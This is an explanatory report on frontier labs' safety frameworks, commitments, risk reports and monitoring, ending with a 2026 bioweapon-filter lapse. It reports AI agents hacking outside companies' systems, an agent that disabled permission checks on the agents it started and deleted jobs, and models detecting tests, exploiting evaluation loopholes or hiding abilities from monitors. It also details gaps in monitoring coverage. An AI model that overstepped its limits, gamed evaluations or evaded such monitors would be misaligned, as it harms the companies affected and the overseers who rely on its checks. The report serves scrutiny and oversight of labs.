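# Responsible-AI programmes at frontier labs: what they publish, whom they let in, and how their commitments can be checked

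## What is a responsible-AI programme at a frontier lab?

A frontier lab is a company that develops AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The usual examples are Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Their main products are general-purpose models, which can write text, program, analyse images and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to safety commitments at a summit in Seoul. The archived text, AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), applies the word "frontier" to general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A model therefore drops out of the category as better ones appear.

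A responsible-AI programme at a frontier lab is the set of policies, teams, publications and outside partnerships that the lab says it uses to manage the harms of its AI. The harms these programmes cover have changed a good deal.

### From bias to severe risks

"Responsible AI" used to mean mostly work on problems of fairness, privacy and harmful content, such as a hiring tool that ranked women below men or a chatbot that produced abuse. Those problems remain, but as general-purpose models improved, researchers and governments also began to worry about rarer and much larger harms. A model might help someone build a biological or chemical weapon, or find and exploit flaws in the software that hospitals and power grids run on. It might also act against its operators' wishes in ways that people cannot stop, which the field calls loss of control.

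The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out the voluntary commitments that several companies made that July. The companies promised to test for newer concerns (weapons risks, cyber capabilities and a model's capacity to copy itself) and for the older ones of bias and discrimination. Two months later, Anthropic (2023) published a policy that covered only "catastrophic risks", meaning disasters that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it, on a scale such as thousands of people killed or losses of hundreds of billions of dollars.

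Much later work has the narrower scope. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact, which the 2025 edition had covered, to concentrate on risks at the frontier of capability. However, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that Cohere's includes illegal discriminatory outputs and Nvidia's includes unlawful discrimination at scale. The same label thus covers different harms at different companies, and a detailed policy on biological weapons is no evidence that a company has a good policy on bias.

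Severe risks also called for a different kind of policy. A company can often find and correct bias once a product is in use, but nobody wants to wait for proof that a model can help cause a pandemic. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma", because acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Labs have mostly responded by promising to add specified protections before going further if tests show that a model has reached a specified level of dangerous ability.

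### The parts of a programme

Those conditional promises make up the safety framework, a published policy in which the lab sets out which severe risks it tests for, the level of capability at which it acts (the capability threshold), and what it then does. In December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with such a policy.

A new model goes through the other parts of the programme in order, starting with internal testing. In an "evaluation", staff usually give the model questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. In red-teaming, they act as attackers and try to draw harmful behaviour out of it. The results go to a decision body, which decides whether to release the model, delay it or add safeguards. The body's make-up varies between companies, and advisers often do much of the groundwork. At OpenAI, for example, a Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the company's accounts of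 how severe harm could come about.

The public can learn some of what a programme did from the documents its lab publishes. A system card accompanies a model's release and describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards. A risk report is a periodic assessment of the danger from a lab's models, including those that only its own staff use.

Outside testers, or third-party evaluators, are organisations outside the lab that test its models or assess its safety practices. Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, estimates in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that there are only a few dozen worldwide.

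Research support is a looser category that covers anything a lab does to help safety research, such as publishing its own findings, funding other people's work or giving outside researchers access to its models. Reporting channels let someone who finds a problem tell a person able to act on it. Outsiders may have a bounty scheme, which pays for reports of flaws, and employees may have an internal line for safety concerns.

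### Where the public promises came from

Four texts mark the main steps by which labs came to make these promises in public.

| Text and date | Who signed | Publication and outside scrutiny | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House voluntary commitments, July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI; eight more companies in September 2023 | Public reports on significant new models; red-teaming by outsiders; bounties or prizes for reporting flaws | No named checker |
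| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, September 2023 | Anthropic alone | The policy itself, as a public commitment | Anthropic's own board approves changes to the policy |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, May 2024 | Ten North American companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI) and six from elsewhere (G42, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai); by February 2025 also 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax, Nvidia | A published safety framework; public information on how the company carries it out; an explanation of any part outsiders play | No named checker |
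| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI, with President Trump | No promise of public reports in the four layers of control; an external auditor or evaluator for each company | The company's chosen auditor and a committee of its own board |

EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) names the first seven companies to sign the July 2023 commitments. These commitments covered less than their headings suggest. Where they mentioned particular models, they applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The companies also agreed to report their tests for dangerous capabilities only as far as they could responsibly disclose them, and each company could decide how far that was. Fortune (2023) noted that some of the commitments called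 for third-party oversight without detailing who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

Anthropic said in *Responsible Capability Scaling* that it was adopting its responsible scaling policy unilaterally, and no government negotiated it. The company credits the idea of such a policy to the Alignment Research Center, the research nonprofit where METR began as a team. The most notable promise in the 2023 version was to pause scaling the company's models, or delay deploying them, whenever their abilities outran its capacity to follow its own safety procedures. Because Anthropic made these commitments alone, it can also release itself from them. The safeguard against that was internal, since every change needed the approval of Anthropic's board, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic's new policy takes aim at catastrophic AI risks*.

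At Seoul, sixteen companies jointly committed to this practice, undertaking to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. MLex (2025) names the four companies that joined just before that summit. The wording on scrutiny is weaker than the table shows. Each company is to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments, academics and civil society take part in assessing its risks, its framework and its adherence to that framework, so a company can comply by explaining that no outsider takes part. The text also sensibly requires that it be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, but it assigns nobody to do the assessing.

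The Accord of 29 September 2026 is a single page. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists its four layers: controls inside the company, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from both the internal team and the external reviewer. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. The Accord goes further on outside scrutiny than the Seoul text, which a company could satisfy by explaining that nobody from outside was involved. It falls short of both earlier shared texts on publication, because the auditor's findings go to the board committee and none of the four layers requires making them public.

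The government did not take on the checking either. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord sets up no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing. Five days after the signing, Trump announced a federal "Super Intelligence Force", but El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found nothing in the published material that gave it a role in enforcing the pledge. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", while Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start" (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

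In December, the companies agreed to hire their external auditors by 31 December 2026 and said they will "aim to" have their board committees review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) reports that they think standards for auditing the controls still need to be developed. A few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of such promises into law, but these four texts are voluntary.

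### Who holds the evidence

Nearly all the evidence about a lab's conduct comes from the lab itself. Its staff train the model, design and run most of the tests, keep the logs and choose which results go into the system card. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged the conflict of interest when the company launched its policy, telling VentureBeat that "there is a temptation to make the tests too easy" when the same company releases and tests the models.

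Outside testers reduce this dependence but don't end it, because the lab decides when they start, how long they have and what they may see. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". Readers of the published results know even less than the testers, since a system card may report an evaluation's outcome but say little about how the testers reached it.

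Some of the secrecy is justified. A full account of how a model helped with a dangerous pathogen would be useful to someone who wanted to cause harm. The Seoul text allows companies to withhold information that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. But outsiders can't tell from a gap in a document whether the lab left it for security, for commercial advantage or to avoid embarrassment.

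Labs sometimes publish things that count against them. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed incidents in 2026 in which their AI agents hacked into other companies' systems. These disclosures are evidence of candour, but they are of limited use for judging what else there is to disclose. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the Accord that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An outsider who could only test the finished model could not have discovered this.

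### Quality, compliance and safety

People who ask whether a lab is "responsible" often mix three questions: whether a promise is good, whether the lab kept it, and whether the system is safe. Suppose a lab promises to test whether each new model can help people make biological weapons, and to hold back any model that reaches a certain score until it has added safeguards. The quality of that promise depends on whether the test resembles what a real attacker would need and whether the score is set low enough. A biologist could judge much of this from the written policy before any testing. Checking whether the lab kept the promise requires records of whether staff ran the test before release, on the version that customers received, and whether the decision body acted on the score. Whether the system is safe depends on the model itself and what people can do with it, including any danger that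 the test missed.

Whether a lab's promise is strong, whether the lab keeps it, and whether its models are safe are separate questions. A lab may fully keep a weak promise, or break a good one by testing a week late on a model that turns out to be harmless. It may also keep a good promise and still release a dangerous model. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the specific settings of the test.

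A simple compliance check is useful as long as nobody takes it for more than that. In METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a tally from December 2025, twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories had published a safety framework and six had not. Of the other two, IBM had instead summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR says that it does not endorse the substance of the documents it lists. This caution is needed. Soon after the Seoul summit, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, complained that people noted which companies had a plan but paid almost no attention to what the existing policies said or whether companies followed them.

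It is easy to make a similar mistake about the Accord. Its external auditor is to assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended" (as quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). The company decides what its controls are intended to do, so an auditor could truthfully report that they all work as intended even if they are too weak. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote after signing that the controls and audits should give people more confidence that each lab's technology "will work as intended". That confidence is justified only if the controls are adequate to the danger, and the signatories have given themselves until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards for those controls in place.

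## Which severe risks do the programmes cover, and what do they promise?

Whether a lab's controls are adequate depends partly on which dangers its safety framework covers. Most frameworks follow the same order. The lab names a risk, sets a capability threshold and tests whether a model reaches it. If one does, the lab adds safeguards and tightens security. The lab then decides on release or internal use and publishes some of what it found.

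METR compared the twelve published frameworks in December 2025 and found that they most often covered three dangers: help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research at the level of a human expert. Some companies also plan for a model that can copy itself across servers and earn money to keep running, for large-scale manipulation such as election interference, or for a model that behaves well only while its developers are watching.

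The twelve have less in common than this outline suggests. All describe protections for released models, and eleven promise to protect the model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run the model. However, only nine set capability thresholds, and only seven say they will try to draw out everything a model can do when they test it. Without that effort, a company can miss dangerous capabilities and truthfully report that it found none.

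### One risk from start to finish

Biological weapons are a good example because nearly every lab covers them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the fullest account of the steps. OpenAI was still classifying its models under this framework in September 2026, although it had announced a rewrite that August.

OpenAI closely tracks a risk only if it meets five conditions. The model must plausibly be able to lead to the harm, and tests must be able to measure the relevant ability. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be something people could not have caused with the tools available around 2021. The damage must be immediate or impossible to repair. OpenAI decided that biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement meet all five conditions.

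It then sets two thresholds for each danger, "High" and "Critical". In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives a novice, meaning anyone with a basic technical background, meaningfully more help in making a known threat than 2021 tools would have. It reaches Critical if it lets an expert develop a new threat comparable to the most dangerous known agents, or if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can make a biological threat from start to finish without human help.

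The tests follow the stages of making a weapon, from the first idea through acquiring and growing the material to releasing it. They cover troubleshooting laboratory procedures and ordering ingredients online, among other tasks. Staff use a version of the model that almost never refuses, because a determined attacker may find a way round refusals, and they give it the best available tools. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. Every covered model goes through automated tests, and staff choose in advance which scores suggest that a threshold is near. Slower studies, such as laboratory experiments or expert red-teaming, may follow as a check.

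The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. It can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for more research. The group makes a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, so the scores alone don't determine its decision.

If the model is at High, OpenAI must have security controls against theft during development and safeguards against misuse before release. Staff write a report on how the harm could happen and the evidence that each protection works. They might argue that the model resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round its refusals), that monitoring would catch a dangerous user in time, or that only trustworthy people will have access. The advisory group judges whether these protections "sufficiently minimize" the risk and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject. A board committee oversees the decision.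 For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, their results and its reasons for going ahead, but it may summarise or redact them.

An outsider can predict that OpenAI will test whether its next major model can help with biological weapons, but would find it much harder to tell which result would stop a release. OpenAI's announcement of the 2025 version, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), advertised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" risk, but the framework gives no figure for how much risk may remain.

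### Where different labs draw the line

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the current version, took effect in July 2026. Its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, which is close to OpenAI's, is significant help to people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. For new weapons, Anthropic describes the attacker in more detail, as a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates. It asks whether the model could replace the world-leading specialist the team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic puts the number of such specialists in the hundreds. This threshold covers only weapons that could cause harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

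The labs also differ in what they compare the model with. Google DeepMind, in the passages METR reproduces, measures the additional harm against a world without generative AI. Meta asks whether its model would "uniquely enable" one of the attacks it has described. Suppose three companies already sell models that give a novice dangerous advice, and a fourth company builds another. The fourth model would still cross OpenAI's line, because it is a large step beyond the tools of 2021. Under Meta's wording, the company could argue that its model enables nothing unique.

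The table compares the frameworks of the five companies usually cited as frontier labs. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are based on METR's December 2025 comparison, and those companies may have revised their policies since.

| Lab and version | Severe risks covered | Thresholds | When it would delay or stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | Known weapons; new weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research in key fields | May pause whenever it thinks fit; some commitments apply only if competitors act in the same way |
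| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | High and Critical for each risk | No release at High until safeguards are sufficient; no further development at Critical until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0, as of December 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment | "Critical Capability Levels" for misuse, AI research and misalignment | Has conditions for halting both release and development |
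| Meta, as of December 2025 | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | Moderate, high and critical, according to how far the model helps someone carry out an attack | Stops development if it cannot mitigate a critical risk; also has conditions for halting release |
| xAI, as of December 2025 | Malicious use, including weapons and cyberattacks; loss of control | Mostly numerical, based on benchmark scores | Has conditions for halting release but none for halting development |

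A misaligned AI system is one that pursues aims its developers did not intend. Meta's framework is quite detailed on weapons but has no threshold for misalignment or automated AI research, two of the risks that worry other labs most.

Even where two labs cover the same risk, they can set different thresholds for it. Anthropic considers its threshold for automated research met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. In Anthropic's example of doubling, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. At twice that speed, one year would bring two years' progress, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

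There are also two ways to reach OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. A model can be a superhuman research scientist, or it can produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI's speed threshold is therefore a fivefold acceleration and Anthropic's is a doubling, although their baselines differ. Even exactly defined thresholds can be hard to measure. In February 2026, Anthropic said that it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that its models had crossed an earlier version of its threshold, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like.

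### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic's policy separates what the company plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the industry recommendations are not company promises. For new chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that the industry have security strong enough to stop even well-resourced attackers from stealing or modifying a model. The company itself plans to cover a wider range of uses with protections at least as strong as those it already uses for known weapons. These protections include classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers), access controls and bounty schemes.

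Anthropic defends the split as an answer to a collective action problem. Its earlier policy promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. It now argues that if a careful lab stopped while others continued, the labs with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful lab would lose its ability to do safety research. It admits that this situation has not yet arisen.

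OpenAI has a narrower clause with a similar purpose. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival. The announcement makes this clause easier to check, because outsiders would at least know when OpenAI had used it.

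The argument about competitors is reasonable up to a point, because a pause by one company may achieve little if four others keep going. But all five can make the same argument, and if they all do, none of them has a reason to stop first.

### Internal use, decisions and outside reviewers

The labs wrote their earliest promises mainly for released products. Much of the danger now arises before release, when staff use a model to write code, run experiments or help train its successor. Anthropic and OpenAI have different policies for this period.

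| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The misalignment threshold applies, for now, mostly to models used inside AI companies; risk reports are to describe how Anthropic monitors them | Safeguards during development for any Critical model; at High for cyberattacks, protection against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use |
| Who decides | Anthropic determines whether a model has met a threshold | The Safety Advisory Group recommends, the leadership decides and a board committee oversees |
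| Outside review promised | Aims to have independent experts review its risk reports; promises at least one such reviewer once a model reaches the automated research threshold | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and testers are available |

According to Anthropic, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, has been able to request outside reviews of risk reports since April 2026 and must approve the choice of reviewer. This makes it harder for managers to pick someone friendly. OpenAI's promise allows more exceptions, because the company can go ahead with a release without any outside testing if it decides that testing is unwarranted or infeasible.

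OpenAI's rules for internal use also have a gap in the biological example. OpenAI requires protection against theft while a High model is in development, but requires safeguards against misuse only before external release. A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal duties in California and the European Union, covers internal models only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model getting round the people and systems that oversee it.

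In summer 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI later acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had not covered every training run and every internal use in which models had tools. The company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous.

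OpenAI then extended the monitoring. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the models it monitors. The rules for alerts and pauses are much more specific than anything in the 2025 framework on internal use, and OpenAI said it needed an approach that went beyond that framework. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided the company's protections by stage, with sandboxes (sealed-off computer environments) during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and defences against misuse and misalignment after release.

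OpenAI's strictest promise, made in 2025, was to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. The company also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 7 August 2026, it decided that its Astra model might have reached Critical for cyberattacks. By 18 August, it had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run on hold, while Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework.

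OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. Two days later, OpenAI released the model with stronger protections, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). A halt under this promise lasts only until OpenAI has specified safeguards it considers adequate. The promise therefore does more to ensure that safeguards are specified before development resumes than to determine how long development stops.

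### Risks that get little attention

The labs disagree most clearly about manipulation. Google DeepMind includes it among the risks it covers. OpenAI removed persuasion from its main framework in 2025 because it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm, and said that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. OpenAI's legal framework does list harmful manipulation, but the company calls its approach "exploratory" and sets no capability levels for this risk, though it does for others. OpenAI thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. This is plausible for influence campaigns, which depend on what many accounts do together, but it means that no test result for manipulation would hold up a release.

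Nuclear weapons get less attention than biological ones, partly because much of the relevant knowledge is secret. OpenAI says that nobody can study the subject fully outside a classified setting. It also points to physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material. Anthropic's weapons thresholds now cover only chemical and biological weapons, whereas its 2025 thresholds also covered radiological and nuclear ones.

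OpenAI's five conditions also exclude harms that build up slowly and that people could later repair, however large they become. The definition of severe harm excludes many smaller disasters too. A cyberattack that killed 200 people would fall short of the "thousands" in OpenAI's main framework, but it would count under the company's legal framework, which sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Both documents apply to many of the same models, so it helps to check which one a spokesperson is quoting.

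### How the written promises score

Researchers have graded all twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, how it analyses and evaluates them, what it does about them, and how it governs the whole process. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

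A company that adopted every leading practice already in use at any of the twelve companies would score 54%, three times the median. Most labs could therefore improve their frameworks a great deal by copying their competitors. But even a company that copied all of these practices would miss nearly half the marks, so their uneven adoption explains only part of the weakness.

These grades are for written promises, not conduct. The standard is also demanding. Aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods, and the researchers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Their most serious criticism, which would hold even under a gentler standard, is that many commitments are too vague for a reader to predict what a company would do, judge whether its planned response would be good enough, or tell whether it had kept its word.

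The labs have a reasonable argument for flexible wording. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which protections will then be enough. Its experience with its first policy supports this. That policy called for tests every three months, with a safety buffer to allow for a sixfold increase in scale. In 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round three days late because its staff were improving the tests, and that its methods could not produce confident predictions for the buffer. It extended the interval to six months and concluded that its policies needed more flexibility. Microsoft, in a passage that METR quotes, similarly argues for descriptive thresholds while understanding of these risks is still developing.

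This is a good argument for flexibility in choosing tests, because a fixed pass mark can become obsolete within months and a lab that keeps to it may end up measuring the wrong thing. It is a weaker argument for vague procedures, since a company doesn't need a mature science of evaluation to promise that an outsider will test every major model, or to name the person who can block a release. Even with better tests, OpenAI's phrase "when available and feasible" would leave open whether outside testing will happen at all.

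Anthropic concedes that flexibility has a drawback, since developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good risk assessment. It thinks the best remedy is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate.

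## What do labs publish about their models' risks?

Outsiders can judge a developer's safety arguments only if they can read them, and most have access only to what the lab publishes. Labs publish five main kinds of document.

| Document | Who writes it | When it appears | What a reader could test |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | The lab, sometimes with outside testers' findings | Usually with the model's release; the lab may correct it later | Scores on public benchmarks; how the released model behaves |
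| Risk report | The lab | At Anthropic, every three to six months, whether or not there is a release | Whether the argument is consistent and agrees with the lab's other documents |
| Safety case | The lab, for a stated use of the system | Ideally before the decision it is meant to justify | Whether each step follows from the evidence given |
| Incident report | The lab; sometimes also the victim or an evaluator | After someone discovers the problem | Dates and events that another party also recorded |
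| Model specification | The lab | The lab revises it from time to time | Whether the released model behaves as described |

They overlap a good deal. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, for example, contains something close to a safety case as well as accounts of several incidents.

### System cards

A system card covers one model or a few closely related ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview and its separate *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) are both dated 7 April 2026. The update assesses the danger that the model might act against its developers' wishes.

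Cards can change after publication. The day after the Mythos Preview card appeared, Anthropic removed a quotation from an older model that it had wrongly attributed to the new one. In June, it changed the alignment risk in the summary of its next major card, for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from "low" to "very low" to match the body of the document. Anthropic listed both changes at the front of the cards, which is good practice, but anyone quoting a card should still check which version they have.

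A reader with access to the released model can repeat the public benchmarks. The tests for dangerous capabilities are harder to repeat, because labs often run them on versions without safeguards, which customers can't get. The results that matter most for biological weapons are therefore among the hardest for an outsider to check.

Labs also differ in how much they report about this risk. Anthropic's August report has a chapter on biological and chemical weapons, which covers trials of how much the models help people and comparisons with experts. OpenAI's framework would allow the company to publish only a summary. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no mention of any safety testing before release in the system card for v3.2, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Readers could not tell whether the company had run no tests or had kept the results to itself. DeepSeek publishes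 its model weights, so outsiders can run the tests themselves, but by then nobody can recall the model if the results are bad.

A card's narrow scope can also mislead people by leaving out more important news about the company as a whole. The card for Mythos 5.2, from November 2026, says that Anthropic does not consider the model to have met the company's threshold for automated research, "though this assessment is uncertain". A day later, Anthropic told investors in a stock-market filing that it had determined that the threshold was met. As Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, both statements can be true because the card assessed one model, while the filing relied on the company's overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

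### Model specifications

A model specification describes how a lab wants its models to behave, including what they should refuse and whose instructions take priority. OpenAI calls its version the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its a constitution. These are the easiest of the five documents to test, since anyone with access to a model can put it in a situation the text covers and compare its response with the text. A few failures show that the model doesn't always follow the specification, but not how often it fails or whether it would behave differently if it recognised the test.

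The specification also affects the lab's own risk assessment. In its August report, Anthropic calls a model's internal processing misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would object to it on certain grounds, including inconsistency with the constitution. If the constitution omits a problem, the company could therefore fail to look for it.

### How the August 2026 Risk Report argues

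*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the work as practice for obligations that the company might later take on. It came out in October and covered the state of risk that summer. Anthropic published its first full Risk Report in February 2026 and its second on 14 August.

The second, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), has 186 pages and covers events up to 15 July. Its three main chapters deal with misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, which it divides into known and new ones. Later chapters describe failures in Anthropic's safety processes and its protection of model weights. None of the four resulting risk ratings is above "low". Cyberattacks have no chapter or rating of their own, although the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) argues that they caused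 more of the report's changes than anything else.

A report of this kind can cover models that no system card would. This one disclosed "Model 2", which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and has no planned release. However, Anthropic's policy requires a report to cover an internal model only when the company itself determines that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos*, a post that accuses the company of failing to publish a required document, quotes the policy.

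The misalignment chapter is the closest to a safety case. It divides the danger into three kinds: misalignment that Anthropic knows about, unknown misalignment that appears across many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. For each kind, the risk is

probability that it occurs × harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

Eight claims then support the rating:

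1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to plan and carry out harm without giving themselves away.
2. The expected harm from known misalignment is low.
3. Severe misalignment that is widespread and unknown is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from unknown misalignment in particular situations is low, though Anthropic is less confident of this.
5. Safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from known misalignment and from the kind confined to particular situations.
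6. They are somewhat likely to do so for the widespread kind.
7. The eight routes to disaster that Anthropic examined, such as a model copying itself out of the company or planting flaws in code, are enough to consider.
8. The risk that someone has deliberately made a model misaligned is low.

Anthropic says that many of the other claims would fail without the first. The evidence for the first claim is that the models did badly when tested on their ability to reason opaquely, leave things out of their written reasoning and disguise their actions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks the claim is probably true for now, but he worries that a model with strong covert abilities might also recognise the tests and hide those abilities, which would produce much the same results.

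He found another problem just by reading closely. Anthropic rated the overall misalignment risk "low" but said that its arguments probably still supported "very low". Claim 8 alone puts one part of the risk at "low", so the total can hardly be lower. He also sees no strict definition of these ratings, and nobody can readily measure the quantities in the mathematical-looking formula.

### What a reader can do with the numbers

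The chapter on weapons does give some probabilities. For a new weapon much worse than COVID-19, Anthropic estimates a 1–10% chance that a given well-resourced group tries to make one, a 1–10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5–20% chance per decade that a finished weapon is used or escapes. Multiplying these gives a combined chance for one group of between 1 in 200,000 (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05) and 1 in 500 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2).

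Ten such groups would raise this range to between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the overall range Mowshowitz reports. He thinks several inputs are too low, given how often states have attempted such programmes and how often pathogens have escaped by accident. This kind of disclosure is useful because a critic can replace an input and see how much the estimate changes.

Outsiders can't check some other figures. Anthropic used CoBench, a set of technical problems its staff had already solved, to judge whether AI could replace its researchers. Mythos 5 found the underlying cause 50.3% of the time, and Model 2 did so 62.8% of the time. Anthropic thinks a score of about 85% would indicate a model able to replace its researchers. Outsiders don't have the problems or Model 2, and they can't tell whether 85% is the right threshold.

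Some of the most valuable figures that labs publish are unfavourable to them. Labs monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intent, and they try not to reward or punish that reasoning in training, since the model might learn to hide what it is doing. Anthropic found that it had accidentally let the reasoning influence rewards in 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Mythos 5. Several times, it believed it had removed almost all of this influence and then found more. According to the report, this made Mythos Preview's reasoning less useful for monitoring, which weakens some of the evidence in the misalignment chapter.

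The report also discloses how little the company monitors some internal use. One automated monitor examines a 25% sample of the potentially consequential actions in common coding tools, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use. Staff then read about 50 of the most worrying cases a week. In one incident, an employee whose AI use was not monitored set an agent to work on a cluster of computers with very sensitive resources. That agent started others with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic believes the deletion was a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm it.

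### A gap that lasted eleven months

The most serious disclosure was that Anthropic's filters against dangerous biological requests did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 people vetted by outside vendors generated 133 million exchanges in that time. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the filters and the record of what they would have flagged.

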